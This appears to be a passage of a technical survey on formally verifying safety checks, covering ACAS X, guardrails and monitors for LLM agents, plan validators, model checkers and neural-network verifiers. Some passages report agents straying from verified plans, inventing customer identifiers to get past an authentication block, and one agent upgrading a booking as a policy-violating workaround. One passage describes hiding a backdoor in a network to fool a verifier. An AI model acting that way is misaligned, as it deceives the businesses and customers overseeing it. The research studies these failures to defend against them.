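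To find out how often the check would intervene in ordinary traffic, Pek and Althoff recorded four drives by a human along a 17-kilometre route near Munich. They then treated the driver's inputs as the proposals to check. In the drive with the most interventions, the check rejected 101 of 6,157 proposals, or 1.64%. The researchers examined each case by hand:

| Reason for rejection | Cases | Verdict |
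|---|---|---|
| The driver followed another vehicle too closely | 26 | Justified |
| The car's picture of its surroundings was too uncertain | 18 | Justified |
| A pedestrian suddenly entered the road | 3 | Justified |
| The model lacked right-of-way rules | 33 | Needless |
| The solver missed a fail-safe manoeuvre that existed | 14 | Needless |
| A vehicle drove off the edge of the map | 7 | Needless |

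More than half of the rejections were therefore needless. Drives averaged 23 minutes, so there were roughly two needless rejections a minute, although several can belong to one event, as all seven map errors did. A "justified" rejection doesn't mean that a crash was close, since 18 of these were based only on what the sensors couldn't rule out.

The longest needless intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30%, a deceleration of about 2 m/s² at the route's average speed. Pek and Althoff think passengers wouldn't immediately notice, but many would feel it, and the driver behind would have to react. The largest group of needless rejections should be the easiest to remove, because it comes from missing traffic rules. The solver failures matter more, because a car in real danger would depend on the same solver.

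### Intervening at the last safe moment

Pek and Althoff start each fail-safe manoeuvre at the last point where it still works, so the main planner keeps control for as long as possible. Kouskoulas, Schmidt and colleagues apply the same principle to ACAS X in *Provably Safe Controller Synthesis Using Safety Proofs as Building Blocks*.

Their safety controller draws on proofs like those behind the ACAS X safe regions. It has a library of seven plans, each made up of one or two advisories, such as "descend at 1,500 feet per minute" followed by "descend at 2,500 feet per minute". Every second it tests the plans, allowing for a pilot who takes up to five seconds to respond:

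- If at least one plan would still be safe after another second of any advice from ACAS X, the controller does nothing.
- If a plan is safe only when it starts now, the controller accepts the ACAS X advice if it fits a safe plan, and otherwise favours advice that does.
- If no plan is certain to be safe, it favours the one with the greatest guaranteed vertical separation.

The team used Coq, an interactive theorem prover, to prove that the program calculates this guaranteed separation correctly. They then added the controller to ACAS X as another online score, so it could influence the choice of advisory without a rewrite of the rest of the system. They also tested the controller on its own.

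The main test used simulated encounters in which ACAS X gave advice that could end in a near mid-air collision (NMAC) even though safe advice existed. When sensor errors stayed within the limits assumed in the proofs, the safety controller prevented every NMAC.

The real tracking software was much less accurate. In one encounter, the horizontal distance between the aircraft fell from 600 to 500 feet within seconds, while the estimate appeared to jump from 50 to 800 feet. The team ran the difficult encounters with this kind of noise but set the safety controller to expect exact data. ACAS X alone had a near mid-air collision in about 90% of them. Adding the safety controller reduced the rate to about 45%, and the rate was even lower with the safety controller alone. Later versions of ACAS X have more stable tracking.

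A controller that waits until the last safe moment is especially vulnerable to bad data, because it has no time in reserve. If it overestimates the distance for even a few seconds, it can start a plan too late. Engineers can make it allow for larger errors, but it will then intervene earlier and more often.

The difficult encounters are also rare. Across 500,000 simulated encounters typical of US airspace, the safety controller lowered the probability of an NMAC only from 1.69 to 1.63 in 10,000, a 3.6% reduction. If the standard deviations in the paper measure the uncertainty of these estimates, a difference that small could be due to chance.

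## Checking the plans and tool calls of language-model agents

A language-model agent acts through tool calls, which are requests to other programs, such as "cancel reservation RES123" or "write this file". The model reads a person's request, picks a tool, reads the result and picks the next tool. The rules it should obey are usually written in ordinary language, for example in a returns policy. A solver can't use them in that form, so checking the agent formally depends on translating the rules into logic.

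### From a returns policy to a checked refund

A typical pipeline has four stages:

1. A language model translates the written rules into formulas, a step called autoformalization. A person may review the result.
2. The agent writes its plan in a restricted language that a program can convert into a transition system or a logical formula.
3. A solver searches for a path through the plan that breaks one of the formulas. If it finds one, the agent revises the plan.
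4. During the work, a monitor tests each tool call before it takes effect, because nothing forces a language model to follow its own plan.

Suppose a shop allows refunds up to day 30, and only after an identity check. Let d be the number of days since the purchase. For every refund r, there must be an identity check c such that:

step(c) < step(r) and customer(c) = customer(r) and result(c) = passed and d ≤ 30

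The requirement that the check be on the same customer isn't in the written rule, nor is the requirement that the customer pass it. A shop assistant would assume both, but a solver would accept a failed check on someone else unless the formula excludes it.

The agent's plan begins by looking up the order, and then splits into four cases:

| Case | Calls after the lookup | Does it obey the formula? |
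|---|---|---|
| d above 30 | None; the agent refuses | Yes |
| d at most 30, item faulty | Refund, then identity check | No |
| d at most 30, item not faulty, customer passes | Identity check, then refund | Yes |
| d at most 30, item not faulty, customer fails | Identity check; the agent refuses | Yes |

The solver combines the conditions along each path with the negation of the rule. On the path for faulty items, the refund is step 2 and the identity check is step 3, which breaks the rule. The solver can return the counterexample "d = 12, item faulty", which a tester who tried only ordinary returns would have missed. The agent then revises the plan to check identity first and refuse anyone who fails. The constraints are now unsatisfiable, so the plan obeys the rule for every order and every value of d.

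The monitor keeps a log of the agent's calls. If the agent departs from the plan and proposes a refund when the log contains no successful check of that customer, the monitor blocks the call and returns the reason to the agent.

### A valid proof of the wrong rule

Now suppose the translation turns "up to day 30" into d < 30. A plan that refuses refunds from day 30 passes the check with a correct proof, but the shop turns away customers on the last day they are entitled to a refund. If the plan had used d ≤ 30, the solver would have rejected it with the counterexample d = 30. A person might notice the mistake from the counterexample, but an agent that repairs its plans automatically would replace the right limit with the wrong one. If the translation were d ≤ 31 instead, a plan that used that limit would also pass with a valid proof, and the shop would give refunds on day 31, after the entitlement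 has ended.

*Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) presents VERIMED, a tool that looks for such problems without a reference answer. It uses an SMT solver to compare different formalizations of the same requirement. Two formulas a and b are equivalent if ¬(a ↔ b) is unsatisfiable. For the two versions of the refund rule, the solver finds that they give different results at d = 30, so the shop's manager can be asked which result is intended. The comparison can't detect a mistake that appears in every formalization.

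Trying a few sample orders is less reliable, because both versions allow a refund on day 12. *LEANGUARD* (2026) uses the theorem prover Lean to verify guardrails for tool calls. It cites work on a model trained to detect wrong translations of this kind, which leave the solver's verdict unchanged.

A translation may also contain contradictory assumptions, from which a solver can derive anything. *Sequent-Prover* (Ganguly, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains language models to write their own input for Z3, and guards against this by counting a claim as proved only if the premises are satisfiable by themselves and unsatisfiable together with the claim's negation. Training raised the smallest model's accuracy from 85.6% to 97.0% on 7,254 problems, and the share of problems it answered correctly in all four attempts from 64.1% to 91.7%. The largest model already had 99.1% accuracy before training.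 These figures count right answers, mostly to multiple-choice questions, and a right answer can come from a wrong formula.

Direct measurements of translation are less encouraging, but they are older. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, cites a benchmark on which GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning tasks into PDDL. Its output was valid PDDL in 96.1% of cases but described the right task in only 24.8%. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%. Current models are probably much better. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that a pipeline built on GPT-5.4 used PDDL to solve every task in three of four problem sets, which would have been very unlikely if most of its translations were wrong. However, those tasks were standard planning puzzles, which leave less room for interpretation than a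 returns policy.

A solver-based checker can also make errors outside the solver. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) analyses 41 errors by a checker that tests whether a model's output follows its instructions, and none came from the solver's logic. The checker wrongly accepted 23 outputs because GPT-4.1 altered the text while passing it on for checking. It wrongly rejected 18 others, mostly because GPT-4.1 misjudged a requirement about meaning, and in one case because GPT-4.1 added a requirement that was not in the instructions.

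### How Soteria verifies a plan

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) presents the most complete version of the pipeline, tested on airline bookings, shop orders and office tasks. A language model drafts the formulas, and people then compare them with the written policy clause by clause. This took a few hours for each of the three sets of tasks and produced 98 formulas.

Some formulas control the order of calls, such as a rule that the agent must identify a customer before changing an order. Others restrict values, for example by limiting a booking to three gift cards. A third kind tracks where data comes from, so that a refund amount must come from an earlier lookup and not be invented by the model. For office tasks, some formulas forbid deleting data files, and others require the agent to read each file back after writing it.

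Soteria's plans are guarded transition systems. Each state is a stage of the work, each transition makes at most one tool call, and a guard such as "hours since booking ≤ 24" determines which transition the agent may take. Standard procedures become sub-plans. For a request to cancel a booking and refund the money, the agent can use one sub-plan for each part and has to write only the plan that connects them.

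Each tool has a contract, which consists of a condition on its inputs and a promise about its outputs. The program verifier Dafny then checks three things:

- Every call satisfies the tool's input condition.
- The plan can't get stuck, because at least one guard is true wherever the plan branches, and it has no branch that can never run.
- Every path to an end state obeys every policy formula.

For the last check, Soteria adds a step counter, a log of calls and a record of where each value came from, all of which exist only in the proof. In an example from He and colleagues, a plan cancels a booking made within the last 24 hours but never checks whether the passenger has already flown part of the trip. At the end state, the log contains the cancellation but not that check, so Dafny rejects the plan before the agent calls any tool.

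Dafny treats a sub-plan like a tool and uses only its contract. In one comparison, 65 of 68 plans passed within the allowed attempts when the agent could use sub-plans, compared with 38 of 60 when it had to write each plan in one piece. If a plan still fails after eight retries, Soteria uses the best partly verified version and relies on the monitor.

The monitor adds each proposed call to the log and evaluates the formulas on the extended log, without a solver. It can't block an omission, such as a failure to read a file back. The plan therefore has to include the required step on every successful path, and the monitor checks for unmet obligations at the end. When the monitor blocks a call, the agent can consult the plan for another way to proceed.

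### Violations prevented and tasks lost

He and colleagues ran 207 tasks with each of four language models. The violation counts in this table are totals for all four models, while the completion rates are for the strongest, Claude Opus 4.6.

| | Airline (50 tasks) | Retail (114 tasks) | Office tools (43 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations without guardrails | 93 | 71 | 141 |
| Violations with Soteria | 0 | 0 | 0 |
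| Completed without guardrails | 64.0% | 53.5% | 30.2% |
| Completed without guardrails and without a violation | 52.0% | 46.5% | 11.6% |
| Completed with Soteria | 88.0% | 90.4% | 18.6% |

The team counted violations with the same formulas that the monitor enforces, so finding zero violations shows that the monitor works, but not that the formulas match the policies. While auditing the results, the team had to correct some wrongly encoded formulas and add missing ones, even though people had already reviewed the set.

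The monitor also prevented more violations than the proofs did, because a proof about a plan can't prevent violations when the agent departs from that plan. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.4-mini committed 13 violations with an unverified plan, 10 with a verified one, and 12 with a verified plan built from sub-plans. Only adding the monitor reduced the number to zero.

Plans are more useful for finishing the work. Without guardrails, Opus often gathered all the information for a retail request and then handed the customer to a human colleague. It made the change in only 57% of the tasks that needed one, compared with 100% under Soteria. The team had set the models to low reasoning effort, so some of this gain might disappear at higher effort.

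Agents completed fewer office tasks with Soteria. Opus finished 13 of the 43 tasks without guardrails and eight with Soteria, and Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from seven to four. How much this matters depends on the rules being enforced. Eight of Opus's 13 successes without guardrails broke at least one rule. However, the most common violations on these tasks were failing to read files or folders before writing and failing to check the result afterwards, and a file can be correct even if the agent doesn't check it.

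In one airline case, a customer wanted to cancel two reservations. GPT-5.4-mini, running without guardrails, first upgraded one of them to business class, which made it eligible for cancellation. The benchmark gave full marks because the database ended in the expected state, but He and colleagues describe the upgrade as a workaround that the policy doesn't permit. Yet an agent would satisfy both published formulas on cancellation if it upgraded the booking, looked it up again and confirmed that no flight had been flown.

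Soteria's proofs also assume that tools behave as their contracts describe. The monitor stops the agent if a result breaks the contract, but it can check only the data the tool returns. If an out-of-date database lists a passenger as not having flown, every formula is satisfied and the agent cancels a used ticket. Plans also can't contain loops. On the airline tasks, Soteria raised the average cost with Opus from $0.32 to $0.80 a task, because the agent writes a new plan at each turn of the conversation.

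### Blocking, steering and predicting

The survey by Dantas and colleagues divides the field by purpose (specification, verification or enforcement) and by when the check happens. AgentProof, for example, checks an agent's workflow before it runs. Of 18 workflows, 27% had structural defects and 55% failed a policy that required human approval. AgentProof can check a workflow graph of 5,000 nodes in under a second, but developers must define the whole workflow in advance.

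As a language model writes a tool call, Agent-C uses an SMT solver to exclude any continuation that would break a rule, so the model produces a permitted call instead of having a forbidden one rejected afterwards. With GPT-5, the share of runs that followed the rules rose from 83.7% to 100%, and task completion rose from 66.1% to 70.6%.

A guard that only blocks unsafe actions can work badly. In one experiment in the survey, a guard stopped up to 94% of two small models' unsafe actions, but in most settings the models completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. After a block, they often invented customer identifiers to get past the authentication check. Dantas's team rates the certainty of this finding as very low because it comes from a single study. Soteria's results suggest that an agent does better when the guard also offers an alternative, although those tests used stronger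 models.

AgentGuard observes an agent at work, learns a Markov decision process from its behaviour, and uses probabilistic model checking to calculate how likely the agent is to break a rule. The simplest way to learn such a model is to count how often the agent moves from one state to another. If it has been in a certain state 200 times and moved from there to an unsafe state 28 times, the estimated probability of that move is 0.14.

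*ProbGuard* (2025) describes a similar method that learns a Markov chain, which has no separate choice of actions, from runs recorded before deployment. In the paper's example, a household agent plans to leave the kitchen with the stove on. The model checker PRISM calculates a 0.86 probability of staying safe, below the required 0.9, so ProbGuard adds a warning to the agent's prompt that gives the rule, the current state and the risky transition. Dantas and colleagues report that such warnings cut household agents' unsafe behaviour by 65%, while the agents still completed 80.4% of their tasks.

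The learned model may be wrong about the agent. Simple counting gives a probability of zero to any event that hasn't yet happened in a given state, even if the agent has been in that state only a few times. An update to the language model can make the old counts irrelevant. AgentGuard keeps learning as the agent runs, whereas ProbGuard doesn't update its model after deployment.

Some rules depend on unreliable detectors, such as a program that looks for personal data in outgoing messages. Suppose two detectors each miss 5% of messages containing personal data, and a message leaks only if both miss it. The risk of a leak is then 0.25% if the detectors' errors are independent and 5% if they always miss the same messages. Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, calculate upper bounds that hold however the errors are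 correlated, and in this example the bound is 5%.

### A solver or a second language model as judge

Instead of writing formulas, many developers ask a language model whether each action complies with the written policy. This is much easier to set up, but the verdict isn't guaranteed to be sound. *Certified Correctness in Neural Constraint Reasoning Requires Symbolic Integration* (2026) argues that a learned judge is sound only with some probability. If a language model only translates into formulas for a sound solver, the solver's guarantee still holds, but it covers only the formula, which may be a bad translation.

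He's team tested such a judge for comparison, using the same model that ran the agent to read the full policy and rule on each call. On the airline tasks, violations fell from 29 to 23 with GPT-5.4-mini and from 28 to 23 with Haiku, but stayed at 25 with Gemini 3 Flash and at 11 with Opus. The judge was at a slight disadvantage because it was not given the formulas that the team used to count violations. Dantas and colleagues also report a study in which judges found at most 90% of the errors in plans. They warn that a model may justify its own unsafe plan when asked to review it.

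Unlike a formula, the judge can apply rules nobody knows how to formalize, such as a ban on misleading customers. It also reads the original words "up to day 30" each time, though it may sometimes misread them. A wrong formula gives the same wrong answer until someone corrects it, but that one correction fixes every later decision. A reviewed formula is therefore the better choice for rules about order, amounts and dates.

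### Amazon's automated reasoning checks

Amazon sells solver-based Automated Reasoning checks as part of Bedrock, its service for running language models. According to *VERAFI* (2025), the checks implement a method by Bayless and colleagues. In the first stage, which a person can guide, a language model turns a company's policy into rules in SMT-LIB, the standard input language for SMT solvers, and pairs each rule with a version in ordinary language. In the second, the system translates each statement it has to check and tests it against the rules. For example, if the policy allows refunds through day 30 (d ≤ 30) and a chatbot tells a customer that day 30 is too late, the solver can show that the statement contradicts the rule.

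*LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) reports a soundness above 99% for this method, based on the vendor's own tests on its own benchmarks. "Soundness" here is a measured rate, not the logical property, and means that the system very rarely confirms an invalid statement. If it confirmed one in every hundred invalid statements, a chatbot that made 10,000 invalid statements a day would still have about 100 of them approved. The rate also doesn't measure how many correct statements the system fails to confirm.

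### Plans written by language models

Early language models were poor planners, and researchers used validators to compensate. In 2024, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues proposed LLM-Modulo, in which a language model writes a plan and outside checkers, such as a plan validator, report any errors. The language model tries again until the plan passes or the attempts run out. Any plan that passes is valid in the formal model, even if the language model is unreliable.

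The best models now need less help. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave language models 360 new PDDL tasks and no tools, and checked every plan with VAL. They also replaced all the names in the tasks with random strings, so that the models couldn't rely on what words like "truck" mean.

| Planner or model | Solved with normal names | Solved with random names |
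|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Some of the plans had several hundred steps. The results varied by domain. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 tasks in Spanner but only 16 of 45 in Rovers, where LAMA solved 34. Gemini also identified four of the eight domains behind the random names, so it may have drawn on similar tasks from its training. But in the four it did not identify, it solved only seven fewer tasks than before.

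These results weaken the old argument for validators, that language models can't plan. A better argument is that Gemini still failed on 115 tasks, and nothing in the text of a plan reliably shows whether it is valid. VAL can determine this with little computation. Corrêa and colleagues tested only whether the models could find a valid plan, not an optimal one. Classical planners are still clearly better at finding optimal plans, and they typically solve a task within seconds on one processor core, while the language models need clusters of graphics processors.

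Whether a model should plan directly or translate the task for a classical planner now depends on the model. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* reports that translation raised GPT-5-mini's average success rate from 76.6% to 91.6% but made almost no difference to Gemini 3 Flash, which already solved about 97% of tasks directly.

### The Perseverance drives of December 2025

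NASA checked a language model's plans for the Perseverance rover without using a formal proof. The rover drove 210 metres on Mars on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres on 10 December, following routes that Anthropic's Claude had planned. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) explains that the model used orbital images and slope data to identify hazards such as boulders and sand ripples. It then set waypoints, which are points where the rover takes up new instructions.

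Before sending the commands, engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) ran them through a "digital twin", a virtual copy of the rover, and verified more than 500,000 telemetry variables. JPL says this was to make sure the instructions were fully compatible with the flight software. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, the simulation also projected the rover's positions and predicted hazards along the route.

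The 500,000 variables measure how detailed the simulation was, not how many situations it covered. A proof would have needed a formal model of wheels on sand and would have had to show, for example, that the rover stays safe for every amount of wheel slip within stated limits. A detailed simulation is a reasonable substitute for a proof for one short drive that people review in advance, but it would be a weaker basis for letting a model send routes without review.

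In their own review, the engineers used ground-level images that Claude had not received. These showed the sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor more clearly, so the rover's drivers divided that part of the route more finely. Anthropic, which has an interest in the result, describes the changes as minor.

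## Errors in the checkers and what certification requires

Several of the studies above relied on the plan validator VAL. Krarup's team used it to check alternative plans, and Corrêa's team used it to check plans generated by language models. In *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, Abdulaziz and Lammich found that VAL, a C++ program with many speed optimisations, can accept a plan that doesn't work.

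### Faults in plan validators

The fault is in how VAL compares facts. If an action requires the fact (P OA OB) and the state contains only (P O AOB), VAL treats the precondition as satisfied. Both facts read POAOB without the spaces, which may be how the confusion arises. In a rover task, VAL could accept a drive from site A to site BC because the map contains a road from site AB to site C. Corrêa's tests would have triggered the fault only if their names happened to match in this way, so it probably didn't affect the scores.

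VAL also makes the opposite mistake, sometimes rejecting a correct plan that contains an action with no preconditions. It crashed on 111 tasks from planning competitions. INVAL, whose author wrote it in Lisp to stay close to the definition of PDDL, never finishes if its type checker is on and the task's object types refer to one another in a circle. The competition tasks revealed only the crashes. Abdulaziz and Lammich found the other faults with examples from outside the competitions, and they take this as evidence that testing on benchmarks is not enough for a program whose only purpose is to add confidence.

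A validator should be fast and short enough for a person to check by reading, but these aims conflict. Abdulaziz and Lammich resolved this by writing the validator twice in the theorem prover Isabelle/HOL.

The first version is a mathematical definition that no computer has to run. It defines applying an action in three lines, which remove the deleted facts from a set and then add the new ones. VAL uses 75 lines for this and INVAL uses 23. The definition of a valid plan takes 50 lines, compared with 224 in VAL and 163 in INVAL, but these counts are only a rough comparison because the programs support different features.

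The second version is an efficient algorithm. It stores sets as balanced search trees, uses a graph search to check whether one type is a subtype of another, and tests an action's preconditions and applies its effects in a single pass. The researchers proved in Isabelle that these replacements don't change the result. The final theorem is that the efficient algorithm accepts a plan if and only if the task is well formed and the plan is valid under the short definition. Isabelle then generates the executable code.

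Anyone who wants to trust the validator can therefore read the definition and ignore the fast code. The definition could still be wrong, so the researchers also proved some properties that should follow from it, for example that executing a well-typed plan never produces a state with undeclared facts. Neither the command-line interface nor the program that reads the task file has been proved correct.

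Verified software is often slow. Abdulaziz and Lammich mention a verified model checker that is about 400 times slower than SPIN. Their own verified validator does much better, taking about 1.3 seconds on the slowest plan in the VisitAll domain, compared with about 0.5 for VAL and 51 for INVAL.

*Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (Abdulaziz and Koller, 2022) extended the method to plans whose actions take time. The original definition of such plans reads like an algorithm, adding an artificial action halfway between consecutive events to test the conditions that must hold throughout an action. The new definition requires only that these conditions hold in every state that occurs while the action is running. A proof in Isabelle shows that the same plans are valid under both definitions.

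Checkers of certificates have had faults too. Nicodemus found one in Helve, Eriksson's C++ checker for proofs that a task has no plan. One rule requires Helve to confirm that a set of actions A is contained in another set A′. Because of a slip in one line, the program loaded A′ twice and checked whether A′ was contained in itself, so the test always passed. A false proof could exploit this as follows:

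1. If no actions are available, nothing leads out of the initial state. This is true.
2. The set of all actions is contained in the empty set. This is false, but Helve accepts it.
3. Therefore no action leads out of the initial state. If that state is not a goal, the task has no plan.

An unrelated restriction in Helve blocks this exact proof, but Nicodemus explains that modified versions would work for particular tasks. The Lean replacement still lacks the code for binary decision diagrams, Horn formulas and the other ways of describing sets of states.

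### A planner that denied existing plans

Some planners use a SAT solver to search for plans. They translate the question "is there a plan of at most h steps?" into a formula with a variable for every fact and every action at each step. The formula requires the initial state at the start, the goal at the end, and each action's preconditions before it and effects after it. A fact may change only if some action changes it. Several actions can share a step if none of them deletes a fact that another needs, which keeps the number of steps small. If the formula is unsatisfiable, no plan of at most h steps exists.

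In *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning*, Abdulaziz and Kurz (2023) proved in Isabelle/HOL that a translation of planning problems into SAT formulas was correct, then compared its formulas with those of Madagascar, a leading SAT-based planner. In at least 24 instances, Madagascar's formula was unsatisfiable even though a plan existed within the step limit. This happened because Madagascar's formulas included extra constraints that stopped certain actions from sharing a step even when they could safely do so.

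Suppose two rovers can each reach their goal in one move and can move at the same time, so a one-step plan exists. If a faulty constraint forbids simultaneous moves, the planner wrongly reports that there is no one-step plan. It may then find a two-step plan, which VAL would accept, and nobody would notice the error.

A certificate from the SAT solver would not have exposed the error either, because Madagascar's formula really was unsatisfiable but did not describe the task. The researchers therefore verified the translation itself. In their system, an ordinary solver searches for a solution. A verified program turns any solution back into a plan, and if there is no solution, a verified checker examines the solver's certificate.

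The verified translation program has about 1,200 lines of code, and its proof has about 17,500. The program is roughly ten times slower than Madagascar's translation and often runs out of memory. In the logistics domain, the solver found solutions to 986 of Madagascar's formulas but only 358 of the verified program's. When the verified program produced a formula, the solver usually needed less time than it did for Madagascar's. The program is currently more useful as a reference for testing other planners than as a replacement for them. It also starts from a task that Fast Downward has already grounded, so an error in the grounder would go unnoticed.

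### Probabilities that stop too early

Probabilistic model checkers usually use value iteration, the repeated application of the Bellman equation, to calculate the chance of reaching a state. The method is sound in theory, but a program has to stop at some point, and many stop when the values barely change.

Suppose a system stays in its present state with probability 0.999 and otherwise succeeds or fails equally often. Its probability of success x satisfies:

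x = 0.0005 + 0.999x

The solution is x = 0.5. Value iteration starts with x = 0, and its first step gives 0.0005. A program that stops when a step changes the value by less than 0.001 would report 0.0005 as the answer. If x were the probability of a crash, the program would report a risk of one in two as one in 2,000.

Even with a threshold of one in a million, the program stops after about 6,200 steps at roughly 0.499. The remaining error in this example is always 999 times the last change, so a tiny change does not mean that the answer is close. The analysis of the ACAS X table did not have this problem, because it worked back through a fixed number of seconds.

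The model checkers PRISM and Storm both returned a probability of 0.7248 for a small Markov decision process in *Sound Value Iteration* (2018), at a precision of one in a million. The correct probability is 0.75. Baier, Klein and colleagues warn in *Ensuring the Reliability of Your Model Checker* that results can be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

Interval iteration, which Haddad and Monmege describe in *Interval Iteration Algorithm for MDPs and IMDPs*, supplies a reliable stopping rule. It runs the calculation twice, once from 0 and once from 1. The first sequence never rises above the true value and the second never falls below it. For the example above, the bounds develop like this:

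| Step | Lower bound | Upper bound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0005 | 0.9995 | 0.999 |
| 1,000 | 0.316 | 0.684 | 0.368 |
| 6,905 | 0.4995 | 0.5005 | Just under 0.001 |

After the first step, the gap makes it obvious that the program knows almost nothing yet.

The upper bound can stay above the true value if the system can remain in a loop forever. Suppose the rover with three battery units could also wait at Base without using any charge. Its best chance of success is still 0.9, but the equation becomes V = max(0.9, V), which any V from 0.9 to 1 satisfies. The upper bound starts at 1 and stays there. Interval iteration avoids this by first merging the states of each such loop into one, keeping only the actions that can leave the loop.

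Sometimes the bounds can't show whether a requirement is met. If a specification limits the risk to 0.1 and the tool has narrowed the risk to between 0.0999 and 0.1001, it should report "unknown", as *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2021) recommends.

*Optimistic Value Iteration* (2019) compared plain value iteration with interval iteration and two newer methods on 94 problems from a standard benchmark set, half about probabilities and half about expected rewards. Only plain value iteration gave incorrect results.

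### Certificates for Markov decision processes

Interval iteration can still give wrong bounds if the program that runs it makes errors. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) lists possible sources of error, including ordinary bugs, unsound shortcuts, rounding, and faults in outside software such as commercial optimisers. The paper therefore presents certificates for the final bounds.

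An upper bound is easy to certify. The checker applies the Bellman equation once, and if no state's value goes up, every value in the table is a correct upper bound. In the example, 0.51 passes because 0.0005 + 0.999 × 0.51 = 0.50999, which is less than 0.51. The false answer 0.0005 fails because one step raises it to 0.0009995. Here the test accepts exactly the values of 0.5 or more.

For a lower bound, one step must not lower any value. A bound of 0.49 passes because one step gives 0.49001. But this test alone would also accept a false bound for the waiting rover. If someone claims that its chance of success is 1, waiting gives 1 again, so the value doesn't fall.

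The certificate therefore includes a second number for each state, a bound on the number of steps to the goal. When the checker verifies this bound for the best achievable probability, it considers only actions that support the claimed value. If the claimed value is 1, the only such action at Base is waiting, which never brings the rover closer to its goal. No finite bound is correct, so the checker rejects the claim. For the true value of 0.9, the steep route supports the claim and leads towards the goal.

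Rounding can still make a certificate invalid. Computers usually store numbers to a limited precision and round each result to the nearest number available. Even a tiny error can raise a value that the certificate requires to stay level or fall. When Chatterjee and colleagues added certificates to Storm, ordinary interval iteration produced many invalid ones. One remedy was to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Another was to move each value only part of the way towards its new value at every step, which keeps the sequence moving in one direction. Both can slow the calculation. An exact algorithm that uses ratios of whole numbers produced only valid certificates and was often practical.

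The team certified 396 of 447 test problems with the exact algorithm or the best version of interval iteration. Producing a certificate usually took at most twice as long as ordinary exact model checking, and about 1.5 to 4 times as long with interval iteration. Problems with more than ten million states usually exceeded the 15-minute limit. Checking the certificates also exposed bugs in the team's own additions to Storm.

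The certificates were proved sound in Isabelle/HOL, and a verified checker was generated from the proof. The checker usually handles a Markov decision process (MDP) with a million states within 30 seconds, and much of that time goes to reading the file. The step that builds the MDP from the engineer's description and the programs that write and read the files are still unverified. A mistake in any of these would lead to a correct certificate for the wrong MDP, much like the grounding errors in planning.

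*A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues, 2025) verifies the solver itself, including its rounding, so each answer doesn't need a certificate.

### Rounding errors in network proofs

Rounding occurs in both the verifier and the neural network it checks. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, because the computer can't store 10¹⁶ + 1 and rounds it to 10¹⁶. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. A network's output can therefore depend on the order in which the hardware adds its weighted inputs, but most verifiers treat the network as a formula over exact real numbers.

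Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point error can produce false proofs in practice. They took a verifier meant to give exact answers about image classifiers and adjusted an image's brightness until the verifier only just certified it as robust. Near that boundary, they found permitted changes to the image that altered the network's classification. They also constructed networks for which another kind of verifier, based on approximate bounds, gave wrong results.

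Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, hid a backdoor in a network by combining very large and very small numbers. The verifier's rounding erased the small numbers, so it missed the backdoor. A slight random change to the weights defeats this trick. Most networks contain no such backdoor, but a certifying authority can't assume that every supplier is honest, and the method shows that rounding can cause large errors.

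Competition organisers rarely know the right answers, so Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Testing Neural Network Verifiers*, trained networks with built-in counterexamples. The training also makes these counterexamples hard to find with the usual search methods. Any verifier that claims a proof on one of these problems is wrong. The test exposed bugs in established verifiers. Passing it shows only that a verifier avoided false proofs on these networks.

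A verifier can also output a proof for each answer. Isac, Barrett and colleagues added this to the verifier Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022). The proof is a tree that splits the problem into the same cases as the search. Each branch ends with a list of numbers, and multiplying the remaining constraints by these numbers and adding the results gives a contradiction.

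The repaired junction network from earlier has a short proof of this kind. To show that the vehicle never goes, the verifier assumes y ≥ 0 and derives a contradiction in each case:

| Case | Formula for y | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| First unit inactive | −0.21 | 0 ≤ −0.21 |
| First unit active, second inactive (x ≤ 0.4) | x − 0.41 | 0 ≤ x − 0.41 ≤ −0.01 |
| Both units active (x ≥ 0.4) | 0.39 − x | 0 ≤ 0.39 − x ≤ −0.01 |

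The checker needs only addition and multiplication, which it can do with exact fractions. It also confirms that the cases cover every possibility. On the ACAS Xu networks, Isac's team obtained proofs in almost all cases with little extra running time. In *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023), Desmartin, Isac and colleagues began to build a checker for these proofs in Imandra, a prover with exact arithmetic.

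Exact checking removes the verifier's rounding errors but not those in the network itself. The proof above gives a margin of 0.01, far more than rounding could change in so small a network. If the margin were a billionth, the network on board might behave differently from the one in the proof. An engineer needs to calculate how large the network's rounding errors can be and require a margin that exceeds them.

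### What DO-333 requires of a proof

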